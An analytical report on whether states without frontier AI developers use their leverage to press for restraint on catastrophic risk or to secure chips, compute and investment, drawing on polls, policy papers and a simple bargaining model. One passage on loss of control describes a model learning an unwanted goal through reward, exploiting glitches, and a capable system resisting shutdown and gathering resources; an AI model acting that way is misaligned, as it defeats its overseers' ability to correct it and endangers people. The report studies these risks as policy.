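# Whether countries without frontier AI developers use their leverage to reduce AI risk or to secure access

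## Which states these are, what they hold and what they can ask for

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. The other 190 or so countries use these models, supply some of the inputs, and would suffer if one did enormous damage. They also have votes, markets, money, energy and land that the companies and their home governments want. They could use that influence to make the companies more careful, or to get chips, models and investment for themselves.

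A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A developer state is home to at least one such company, and a non-developer state is home to none, even if it trains smaller models or hosts large data centres. China counts as a developer state because its models are close behind the leading American ones. Since 2023, every model at the top of the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and by 14 months at most.

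Some rich countries are harder to classify. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. South Korea's status is debatable, but Brazil and the members of the African Union clearly have no frontier developers. Hopes of outside pressure rest mostly on countries like these, along with India and the Gulf states.

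Many of them belong to the Global South, a loose grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Some writers prefer the term "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses it for countries with a history of socioeconomic marginalisation, a description that fits Malawi better than Qatar.

India is a borderline case because its government is paying for home-grown models. Through its national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, it has picked 20 model proposals for support and approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, for 237 projects (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). Another state-backed family of models, Chariot-1, followed in November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI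 Mission*, 2026). The start-up Sarvam AI has models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026), and plans one with more than a trillion (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*).

India's effort is ambitious but still small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that capacity, OpenAI would use up India's entire allotment of 9.3 million hours in under six hours, even if every one of those hours ran on an H100.

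The United Arab Emirates trains its own models too, the Falcon series, and it funds foreign developers. An investor can make requests and threaten to leave, but it lacks the legal authority that the United States has over American frontier developers. On a broader count by Stanford HAI, the Middle East and North Africa had released 74 models by the end of 2025, compared with 1,618 from the United States, 849 from China and 21 from South Asia. The figures for poorer regions are low estimates because documentation there is patchy, and the count omits sub-Saharan Africa's small language-specific models.

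### Who has the chips and who writes the rules

Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. How much of it a country has depends a good deal on whether one counts chips by location or by owner.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an October 2026 update, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so, and Europe and Japan get their share before Brazil or Kenya.

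Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. A Microsoft data centre in Mumbai would raise India's share of compute when measured by location, but not when measured by ownership.

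Governments have tried to build their own computing capacity. Stanford HAI counted two public or partly public AI supercomputers in South Asia by 2025, three in the Middle East and North Africa, eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 85 in China. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a country that added none for a year would lose more than two thirds of its share.

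Participation in AI rule-making has also been uneven. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the source of the figure diplomats quote most, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI checked which countries had taken part in seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. It found that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

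| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The figure of 118 is rightly well known, but it has limits. Only a G7 member could have taken part in all seven, since one of them was a G7 statement. The sample also leaves out the UN's own texts, where most of the 118 do their AI diplomacy. And the 118 don't include every non-developer state. India, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia are excluded because they belong to the G20, yet they are among the countries with the most to bargain with.

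The UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026 was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But the process cannot bind the United States or China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out.

### The hope

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or harm of similar scale. Such a disaster would spread beyond the country whose company caused it. The UN advisory body warned that the gains from AI could go to a handful of states, companies and individuals, while the harm from bad decisions was likely to be global.

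This is the basis for the hope that the non-developing majority of countries, which bear the risk and gain little, will want developers to slow down. Suppose a government would accept a new step in AI only if its country's expected gain exceeded the chance of catastrophe multiplied by what the country would lose. If two countries would lose equally but one expects a tenth of the other's gain, that country should tolerate only a tenth of the chance of catastrophe that the other would.

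The argument holds only if governments believe that the chance of catastrophe is more than negligible, expect little from AI, and have some means of making developers listen. Many governments, however, expect a lot from AI. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes hopes for diagnosis in rural India, where doctors are scarce, and for spotting crop disease in Africa. By the same reasoning, a country that wins a bigger share of the gains will accept more risk.

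### What they hold

Leverage is anything a state can give or withhold that a developer or a developer state wants. It comes in several forms.

- Votes and legitimacy: each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and large powers want the numbers. More than 100 countries co-sponsored the AI resolution that the United States put forward there in 2024.
- Markets and users: OpenAI has around a billion users worldwide, and a government can set conditions on selling to the ones who live in its territory.
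- Capital: a Gulf state's investment fund can join a developer's funding round or stay out of it.
- Energy and sites: OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project has partnerships in the Emirates, India and Argentina, among other places, and a host government can grant or refuse the land, power and permits.
- Minerals: a mining country can restrict exports of a metal that chip or server makers need.
- Talent: India can fund laboratories that give its AI researchers a reason to stay. The United States has long been their main destination, but India is now turning from a net exporter of top AI talent into a net importer.
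- Data: a state can require companies to keep its citizens' data inside the country. Sub-Saharan African governments had adopted 71 such measures by 2024, and Washington has told its diplomats to push back against rules of this kind, which suggests that they bite.

No country has large amounts of all of these. The Gulf states have capital and energy, India has users and engineers, and Africa has minerals and 54 of the UN's 193 votes.

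It is also not obvious how this leverage would affect the decisions that matter for catastrophic risk. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, grants that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs. But a small number of companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A ban on mineral exports may make chips more expensive, but it does not make anyone run a safety test unless the government that imposed the ban makes testing a condition of lifting it.

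Using leverage also carries a risk for the country that uses it. Anthony, Sharma and Noor note that governments may fear driving away investment if they pass rules to protect their own public. The 72% figure is a reason not to expect too much leverage from sites, since most of the compute has so far been built in the United States.

### What they can ask for

Demands in AI diplomacy fall into four kinds. The sentences in the last column are invented.

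| Kind | What the state wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Chips, compute, models, money, data or training | "Our universities need a thousand advanced chips at a price they can pay." |
| Inclusion | A seat or a say where AI rules are made | "No body should set AI standards for the world unless African states have a vote in it." |
| Local harm | Protection from harms felt at home, such as bias, job loss, disinformation or extraction of data | "A lender's AI must not turn farmers down because its training data left them out." |
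| Restraint | Frontier developers to test, disclose, slow or stop something because of catastrophic risk | "No company should train a more powerful model until outside inspectors agree that it can control the model." |

Real statements are harder to classify as access or restraint demands. Diplomats often use "capacity building" to mean help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use and govern AI. That is an access demand, even when some of the money would train regulators. "Safety" is the word most likely to mislead. Anthony, Sharma and Noor found that the risks facing the Global South today have less to do with systemic failures of AI than with old patterns of extraction and exclusion, so a minister who calls for safe AI may be worried about biased software rather than a loss of human control. A statement counts as a restraint demand only if the speaker is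 asking something of frontier developers because of catastrophic risk.

Countries made different kinds of requests at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Developing nations called for a greater role in shaping AI rules, which is a request for inclusion (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). A group of 21 countries, without the United States or China, wanted stronger international oversight of the most powerful systems, which leans towards restraint (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, and how to classify that request depends on what the convention would contain.

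Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). It asked for restraint while raising a concern about access. Bundling would go further, with a state asking for both as a package so that nobody could grant one without the other.

### Saying, signing and trading

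What a government says, what it signs and what it trades for are three levels of evidence about what it wants, and they can conflict.

Speeches commit a government to little. A president can call for a pause in AI development and open a data centre two days later without penalty. Speeches are still worth reading, because they show which risks a government has noticed and what it thinks its audience wants to hear.

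A signature carries more weight, because officials have negotiated the wording and other states can quote it back to them. But a text that dozens of governments can accept, such as the New Delhi Declaration from India's AI summit of February 2026, may require very little of them, so it helps to look at what each state tried to add or remove.

The best guide to a state's priorities is what it asks for in a trade. Suppose a Gulf state offers ten billion dollars to an American developer. If it asks for chips in return, it is putting access first. Making the money conditional on outside safety tests would be stronger evidence that it wants to reduce risk than speeches are.

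A state can only trade for what somebody is willing to offer. Washington can offer export licences for chips, and a developer can offer a data centre or cheap subscriptions. It is much less clear who would offer a slower pace of development, or whether one company could deliver it while its rivals carried on. If no state has ever traded for restraint, that may be because none wants it much or because nobody has offered it.

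## The view that they will put access first

Many observers expect countries without frontier AI developers to use their leverage to get chips, money and skills, and to leave restraining developers to others. They argue that poorer countries have more pressing needs than preventing a catastrophe that may never come. Even a government that takes the danger seriously may do better by letting others deal with it.

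The most official expression of this view comes from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), made to the UN dialogue in Geneva that July, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South.

It then made seven requests. Four were for access: money for AI infrastructure, including a proposed Global Fund on AI; partnerships for capacity building; compulsory sharing of knowledge and technology; and support for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A fifth was for countries to control how others mine their national data and to get a fair share of the benefit. The other two were for rules that leave each country room to regulate in its own way, and for a substantive role in setting "AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation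 frameworks".

None of the seven demands is for restraint. Safety comes up only as a subject on which developing countries want a say, which is a demand for inclusion. The South Centre wants these countries to be able to test and verify AI systems, but the purpose is to direct the systems towards sustainable development. The request for open-source models could work against restraint, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published.

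This is only a speech, but a call for restraint would have been easy to make at a UN meeting on AI governance, and the South Centre did not make one.

Poor countries have understandable reasons to put access first. In low-income countries 23% of people use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income ones, according to UN figures cited in *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026). Danish, who works at the South Centre but writes in a personal capacity, argues that governments take on risks they don't understand if they adopt AI too quickly, and get left behind if they move too slowly. Danish's main fear is that poor countries will end up supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere.

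LaForge (2024) writes in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* that countries with advanced AI industries worry mostly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", meaning forgoing what AI could do for their farms, clinics and schools. LaForge uses "misuse" broadly enough to include loss of human control.

### Catastrophic risk as a rich-country agenda

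Some writers go further and object to the focus on catastrophe itself. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes the agenda on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) as "largely North led" and argues that it affects which problems researchers study when money is short. LaForge argues that proposals to pause AI development, or to create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would entrench large companies in rich countries and hold back newcomers elsewhere.

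The most serious charge is that safety policy keeps compute from poorer countries. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) call the American approach "security-through-scarcity" and argue that the Global South experiences it as "enforced technological underdevelopment". They add that people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America face immediate harm from imported surveillance tools, which run on far less computing power and which the American controls overlook.

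They can point to a rule the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. Trusted allies could get advanced chips easily, countries of concern could not get them, and most others faced a quota. Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) reported that African countries were among those with limited access. Gupta and Reddie object that the quotas depended on a country's place in alliances and supply chains, not on any evidence that it would misuse the chips.

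Within four months the department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. The rule was also a national-security measure, aimed largely at keeping chips away from rivals, so a government could oppose it and still want frontier developers to run more safety tests. Still, a minister in Nairobi who hears US officials talk about AI safety has some reason to wonder whether another quota will follow.

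Gupta and Reddie are less convincing when they call compute thresholds a barrier to local innovation. The best-known threshold, in President Biden's 2023 executive order, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All 9.3 million hours of GPU time that India has approved would come to about a third of that, even if every chip were an H100 running non-stop at its rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A start-up in Kenya was not going to reach that threshold. A licensing system with a much lower threshold could be a barrier.

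LaForge works for an American think tank, and Gupta and Reddie are at the University of California, Berkeley, so their work is poor evidence of what African or Indian ministers think. Founding Fuel's *The global politics of AI*, an Indian commentary, is better evidence, and it agrees at least that Global South countries want to secure technology and infrastructure. A worry that originates in the Global North can still be correct. LaForge accepts this, and asks only that the risks that matter to developing countries get equal weight.

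### Why a worried government might still choose access

Now take a government that believes the warnings about catastrophe. It still has a reason to put access first.

Access benefits the country that secures it. If Kenya obtains ten thousand advanced chips, Kenyan universities and companies get to use them. A lower chance of catastrophe benefits every country, including those that gave up nothing to bring it about. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and the usual problem with public goods is that everyone would like someone else to provide them. In this case, a government that asks for safety tests instead of access may lose that access.

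A state choosing alone therefore prefers restraint only if

d × L > b

where d is the cut in the probability of catastrophe that the state can buy with its leverage, L is what it would lose in a catastrophe, and b is what access is worth to it. Both L and b are in years of the country's GDP.

The following numbers illustrate how demanding this condition is, though nobody has measured any of them. Suppose access is worth 10% of a year's GDP (b = 0.10) and a catastrophe would cost 50 years of GDP (L = 50), which is roughly what all of a country's future output is worth today if discounted at two percentage points above the rate of economic growth. The state should then choose restraint only if d is greater than 0.10 ÷ 50 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

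Suppose one state can use its leverage to cut AI risk by 0.025 percentage points. That cut is worth 0.00025 × 50 = 0.0125, or 1.25% of a year's GDP. Access is worth eight times as much, so the state chooses access.

Twenty such states acting together could reduce AI risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth 25% of a year's GDP to each of them, compared with 10% from access. But each can gain even more by defecting, as the table shows.

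| One state's gain, in % of a year's GDP (illustrative) | The other 19 press for restraint | The other 19 take access |
|---|---|---|
| It presses for restraint | 25 | 1.25 |
| It takes access | 33.75 | 10 |

Whatever the others do, the state ends up 8.75 points better off by taking access, because it gains 10 and gives up only the 1.25 that its own pressure would have earned it. If all twenty states take access, each ends up with 10 when it could have had 25. A pact could prevent this, but it would have to cost a defector more than 8.75% of its GDP, which is a very heavy penalty for any treaty to impose.

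### How much depends on the assumptions

The example is simple, and changing it can reverse the result.

In the example, each state's pressure adds the same amount however many others join, but real bargaining may have a tipping point. Suppose developers ignore any group smaller than 15 and grant the full half-point cut once 15 states ask for it. If 14 have already joined, the next one secures a benefit worth 25% of its GDP at a cost of 10%, so it joins out of self-interest. The other five still benefit without joining. But if only three have joined, a fourth gains nothing by joining, and the states may all wait indefinitely.

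Some states may also matter much more than average. A state that could cut risk by more than 0.2 points on its own would choose restraint even without partners. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that such states could exist because the path to highly capable misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might run through a Global South country, particularly if developers need to train models on that country's physical environment.

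But a state with that much influence would also get better offers. Suppose it could reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, a cut worth 12.5% of its GDP. If developers raised the value of the access they offered from 10% to 20% of GDP, the state would choose access again. To choose risk reduction, its government would also have to believe that AI is dangerous. The same paper recommended that advocates try to convince policymakers in the Global South that highly capable AI poses a significant risk, which suggests that some were not yet convinced in 2023.

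The weakest assumption is that a state must choose between access and reducing risk. A government should weigh the benefit of restraint against only the access it would lose by asking for it. If asking for outside safety tests would cost it 1% of GDP in lost investment rather than the full 10%, a benefit of 1.25% is enough to justify asking, even for a state acting alone. How a developer or its home government would treat a country that asked is therefore crucial, and may depend on whether the country can combine its demands for safety and access.

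Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) also reject the trade-off in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. They argue that spending on AI safety and security makes lasting innovation possible in emerging economies. This is plausible for safety work at home, since a hospital is more likely to buy diagnostic software that somebody competent has tested. It gives less reason to think that a government can press a foreign developer to slow down and still get its data centre.

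A government that looks only five years ahead has much less reason to put risk reduction first, because it counts at most five years of lost output. L then falls from 50 to 5, and the threshold for d rises to two percentage points. The half-point cut that twenty states could achieve together is now worth only 2.5% of GDP to each, while access is worth 10%, so even a perfectly enforced pact looks like a bad deal.

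That calculation is a little unfair to politicians. Data centres take years to build and workers take years to train, so much of the value of access also arrives late, and b should shrink too. A leader might also care about citizens' lives for reasons that GDP does not capture. But a leader can get credit for an investment by announcing it before the next election, and would get little for preventing a catastrophe.

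### Hope and worry in the polls

Public opinion could change these incentives. If voters were frightened of AI, a government would have a reason to press for restraint even when its share of the benefit was small.

The newest cross-country poll suggests that voters in developing countries are mostly hopeful about AI. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, as GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative. Loss of human control was among the most common fears overall, but the report does not give figures for that fear by country.

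Two slightly older surveys give national figures. Ipsos (2026) polled about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey from the first half of 2025. It covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate samples of Americans, and Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Brazil and Africa.

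| % of adults | Poushter and colleagues: more excited | More concerned | Equally both | Ipsos: wholly or mostly excited | Wholly or mostly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 16 | 19 | 39 | 69 | 31 |
| Brazil | 10 | 48 | 37 | 61 | 38 |
| Nigeria | 20 | 24 | 36 | 80 | 20 |
| South Africa | 18 | 30 | 42 | 65 | 36 |
| Kenya | 17 | 31 | 43 | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | 71 | 29 |
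| United States | 10 | 50 | 38 | 33 | 66 |

The two surveys got very different results, partly because Ipsos made people lean one way or the other while Pew let them answer "equally". But this difference in wording cannot explain the whole gap in Brazil. Even if every Brazilian who told Pew "equally" had chosen excitement, the total would be 47%, well below the 61% that Ipsos found.

Differences between the samples probably explain much of the rest. In the Ipsos poll, 39% of Indians said they knew a lot about AI, and 83% had used generative AI tools or made images, video or audio with AI in the past year. Pew interviewed people in their homes and found that 35% of Indians had heard nothing about AI and another 26% could not or would not say how they felt about it. Pew's figures are the better guide to the Indian population as a whole, and they show a public that is divided and has largely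 not thought about AI.

Optimism about AI is not limited to online polls. The UN Development Programme surveyed 21 countries, and its report *A matter of choice* lists samples that include about 1,000 people interviewed by telephone in each of India, Brazil, Nigeria and Egypt. The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds* (2025) reports that some 70% of people in countries with low or medium human development expected AI to raise productivity. That question was about benefits, though, and a person can expect AI to be both useful and dangerous.

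Many Indians seem to be both excited and nervous about AI. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country in its data, while excitement rose by two. For the Indian edition of its AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) surveyed people it describes as "affluent Indian online consumers" and found that nearly 80% were excited and 63% were anxious.

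Evidence from the Gulf is limited. Pew did not survey any Gulf state, and the Ipsos figure for the Emirates comes from an online panel of residents, in a country where most residents are foreign nationals. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* lists Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, India, Nigeria, Egypt and China as emerging economies where people consistently trust AI more and see more benefit than risk. People in emerging economies were also more likely to think existing safeguards were adequate, which does not suggest that they want restraint.

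National averages are weak evidence of what governments will do with their leverage. Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a person worried about scams or losing a job would give the same answer as one worried about human extinction. These polls did not include a question about giving up a data centre in exchange for safety tests on a model built in California. An average also gives a farmer and the owner of a cloud-computing company equal weight, while a trade ministry may give the owner more. Public opinion may also matter less in the Emirates, whose rulers do not have to win a general election.

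Even where voters choose the government, they may not constrain its AI policy. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, which would let the Indian government pursue access or restraint without much domestic opposition. Among Nigerians, 79% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and the same share trusted China, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. People who trust the United States and China to regulate AI are unlikely to demand that their own government put pressure on either.

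Brazil is the exception among these countries, because its public is almost as worried about AI as the American public. But most of the world's frontier developers are based in the United States, even though half of the Americans Pew surveyed said they were more concerned than excited about AI, which tied for the highest share in the survey.

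## The view that they have the motive and the means to restrain developers

Other researchers think that countries without frontier developers have good reason to fear advanced AI and some ability to slow it down. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates an AI safety research group called the ILINA Program, co-wrote two papers making this case, one about motive and the other about means.

### Six harms

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) addresses motive, describing six ways in which AI that matches or outperforms people at economically valuable work could hurt poorer countries. Not all of them give a government a reason to restrain foreign developers.

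Poorer countries have long competed on cheap labour, and AI could take that advantage away. Offshored work such as telemarketing and IT services would probably go first, then factory jobs as robots improve, while most of the profits went to the countries that own the models. Slower AI development would give workers time to adjust. But retraining, social protection and a share of the profits would address these losses more directly, and a finance minister worried about them is likely to ask for more AI.

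The paper's concerns about war only partly support demands for restraint. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone, and cheap autonomous drones would let small groups mount bigger attacks at less risk to themselves. Groups that could not build such weapons could get them from foreign backers. The paper's example is Sudan, where critics accuse Iran, Russia and the Emirates of arming the warring sides (the Emirates denies it). Arms control is the remedy for the drone threat. Abungu and colleagues also worry that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The best place to stop that is in the model, before its release, so this risk is a reason to demand restraint from developers.

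AI-enabled repression is an awkward basis for diplomacy, because the threat to citizens comes from their own government, and an autocrat has reason to want the software. AI agents could watch dissidents around the clock and would be less likely than soldiers to disobey orders out of conscience. Many countries without frontier developers have weak courts and poorly enforced privacy laws, so their citizens have reason to want protection from such software.

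One fear is that an AI system that knows a user's history and talks like a friend could manipulate what that person believes. Surveys find that people in emerging economies trust AI more, which may leave them more exposed. Another worry is that models absorb Western values, first from mostly Western training text and then from raters or written principles, and that retraining on local data does little to change those underlying values. These are demands to address local harms. A state can respond with consumer law or by building its own models, which requires chips.

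The remaining risk is loss of control. Developers reward a model for behaviour that looks right, and it may learn a goal that earns the reward but that nobody wanted. Game-playing systems have already won by exploiting glitches. A far more capable system with the wrong goal could resist shutdown, gather resources and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Regulation within Kenya cannot protect Kenyans from such a system in California.

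Abungu and colleagues doubt that regulation at home would be enough for the other harms either. Users can get round a block on foreign AI services with a virtual private network, as they do in China, and the data centres may be abroad. Regulators are also short of money and experts. As of December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. Brazil was arguably an exception, because its data protection authority had ordered Meta that July to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and lifted the order only after Meta agreed to changes.

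They conclude that these countries should act while companies are still developing the technology. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press AI companies and Western countries to "pay special attention" to its effects on the Global South. This request is surprisingly mild for a paper that warns of extinction, since a developer could pay attention to those effects without testing, slowing or stopping anything. Extinction, the harm that most clearly calls for restraint, also threatens rich countries just as much, so poorer countries are still tempted to leave the work to others.

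### Data centres, raters, open models and treaties

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, which Abungu wrote in 2023 with Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, discusses the means. It argues that Global South countries could have influence for four reasons. Developers may train dangerous models in data centres there, they hire people there to rate models' answers, and they publish models that programmers there can modify. These countries have also often shaped treaties and international institutions.

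A government can use the law to restrain AI development on its territory. It can require the operator of a large training run to report it, check who is renting the chips and accept random inspections. On its own supercomputers, it could also insist on a pause if a model showed both dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment.

Most of the sites the paper considered are now too small to train today's most capable models. It relied on an estimate that 10 megawatts was enough to train the most capable models of 2023. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10 megawatts can run at most about 14,000 of them, less than 1% of the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But larger sites are coming. By 2023 Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt in India, and the United Arab Emirates has since joined the Stargate project. A few host countries may therefore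 gain more influence than the paper predicted, while most have none.

Developers can go elsewhere if even those few hosts impose strict rules. Most AI compute is in the United States, so a strict host could lose a training run to Texas, unless American sites were short of power or rival hosts had the same rules. Abungu, Malonza and Adan accept that American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies, and see the hosts' role partly as supporting that regulation.

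The claim about raters is less convincing now than when it was made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Much of this work goes to poorer countries, and one contractor reportedly paid Kenyans $13 to $16 a day to label data. The authors suggest raising the minimum wage for such work and taxing it more heavily, which would make advanced models more expensive to build.

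Doubling the pay of the people who rate AI systems' answers would add little to developers' costs. If developers employed 100,000 raters at $16 a day for 250 days a year, they would spend $400 million, and doubling the pay would add another $400 million. That is less than 0.06% of the capital investment that Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026, which is more than $700 billion. Developers can also use AI systems as raters, and they now do a lot of training on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark.

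A worse problem is that a tax on human feedback could lead a company to build the same model with less safety training, since human feedback is one of the main methods for making models behave as people want. Better pay for Kenyan raters is a good idea for other reasons.

The claim about open models has become more important, but it concerns programmers who modify models rather than the companies that develop them. Programmers can fine-tune an open model, which means training it further for a new purpose. By 2023 a technique called QLoRA had cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48, little enough for a single chip. The authors feared that somebody in India or Singapore could turn a powerful open model into a dangerous one, and proposed compulsory risk assessments and, for the riskiest models, government approval before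 release. Since then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published open models far stronger than any available in 2023. India could reduce this risk by regulating Indian programmers, but that would not restrain OpenAI.

Developing countries have changed some important treaties. In 2001 they won a declaration at the World Trade Organization confirming that governments could override drug patents to protect public health. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import cheap copies. At the Paris climate talks of 2015, India helped secure wording under which rich countries are expected to do more. Developing countries also won decision-making by consensus in the UN's trade and development body.

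But they won medicines, lighter duties and a say, which in this report's terms are mostly access and inclusion demands. The paper's nuclear examples are closer to restraint, since non-aligned countries have spent decades pressing the nuclear powers to disarm, but those powers still have their weapons. The biosafety negotiations of the 1990s are a better precedent for AI.

The paper acknowledged that this influence could also work against safety. If governments came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for development, they might support weaker international rules and relax their own to attract training runs. To counter this, the paper proposed including these countries in negotiations from the start and briefing their officials on the risks. The South Centre's statement in Geneva suggests that the belief has spread.

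### Markets and money

A country can also set conditions on the models that companies sell in its market, though the 2023 paper covers markets in less detail. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined how 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, were using that power at the end of July 2026. They checked each one for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

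Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as model capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse a model before they can act. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample, which may strengthen regulation if they pass.

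Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement over whether a developer would change its model to comply with such a law. One side argues that a company can, at little cost, sell the same model everywhere and hand over more paperwork in the stricter markets. The other replies that the EU's code of practice includes safety measures for the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would cost more than applying those measures worldwide. If the second side is right, Kenyans will get the safer model whether or not Kenya passes a law.

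The analyst Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues discuss, is more pessimistic. Leicht argues that using regulation in countries without frontier developers to constrain frontier development was always a marginal strategy and is now counterproductive, partly because the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht thinks these countries should focus on how people and companies use the models.

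Investment may also give countries less leverage than it seems to. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies, called for a slowdown but said that private investors now have limited influence over the leading developers, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A Gulf state's fund can invest more than Tallinn can, but a developer with plenty of willing investors can turn down one that wants safety tests.

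### Coalitions against superintelligence

Countries that are too weak to restrain developers alone could act together. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* gives the most detailed plan for this, a treaty that could start without the United States or China. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, and middle powers are countries with some international influence but no realistic chance of building it first.

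The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country carried on with dangerous research, the penalties would rise in agreed steps from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would act at once, so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, as if the research were an armed attack. The plan is meant to increase the pressure on outsiders with each new member, until one superpower joins and the other has to follow.

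By rough estimates, India, Brazil, the African Union and the Gulf monarchies have about 40% of the world's people but only a tenth of its GDP at market exchange rates, so they could not start the treaty alone. The European Union and India together would meet both thresholds. Rich members would also have to supply much of the pressure. India could close a large market to American AI services, but it could not cut off OpenAI's supply of chips, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines for making them come from the Netherlands.

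*How can the middle powers avoid getting ...*, by the research group Forethought, instead advises countries such as Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China, and to use Washington's need for them as bargaining power. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence. Its advice is a serious problem for the coalition, because the countries the coalition most needs are the ones that could get the best terms for staying out. Washington could also draw poorer members away one at a time, for instance by offering chips to whichever left first.

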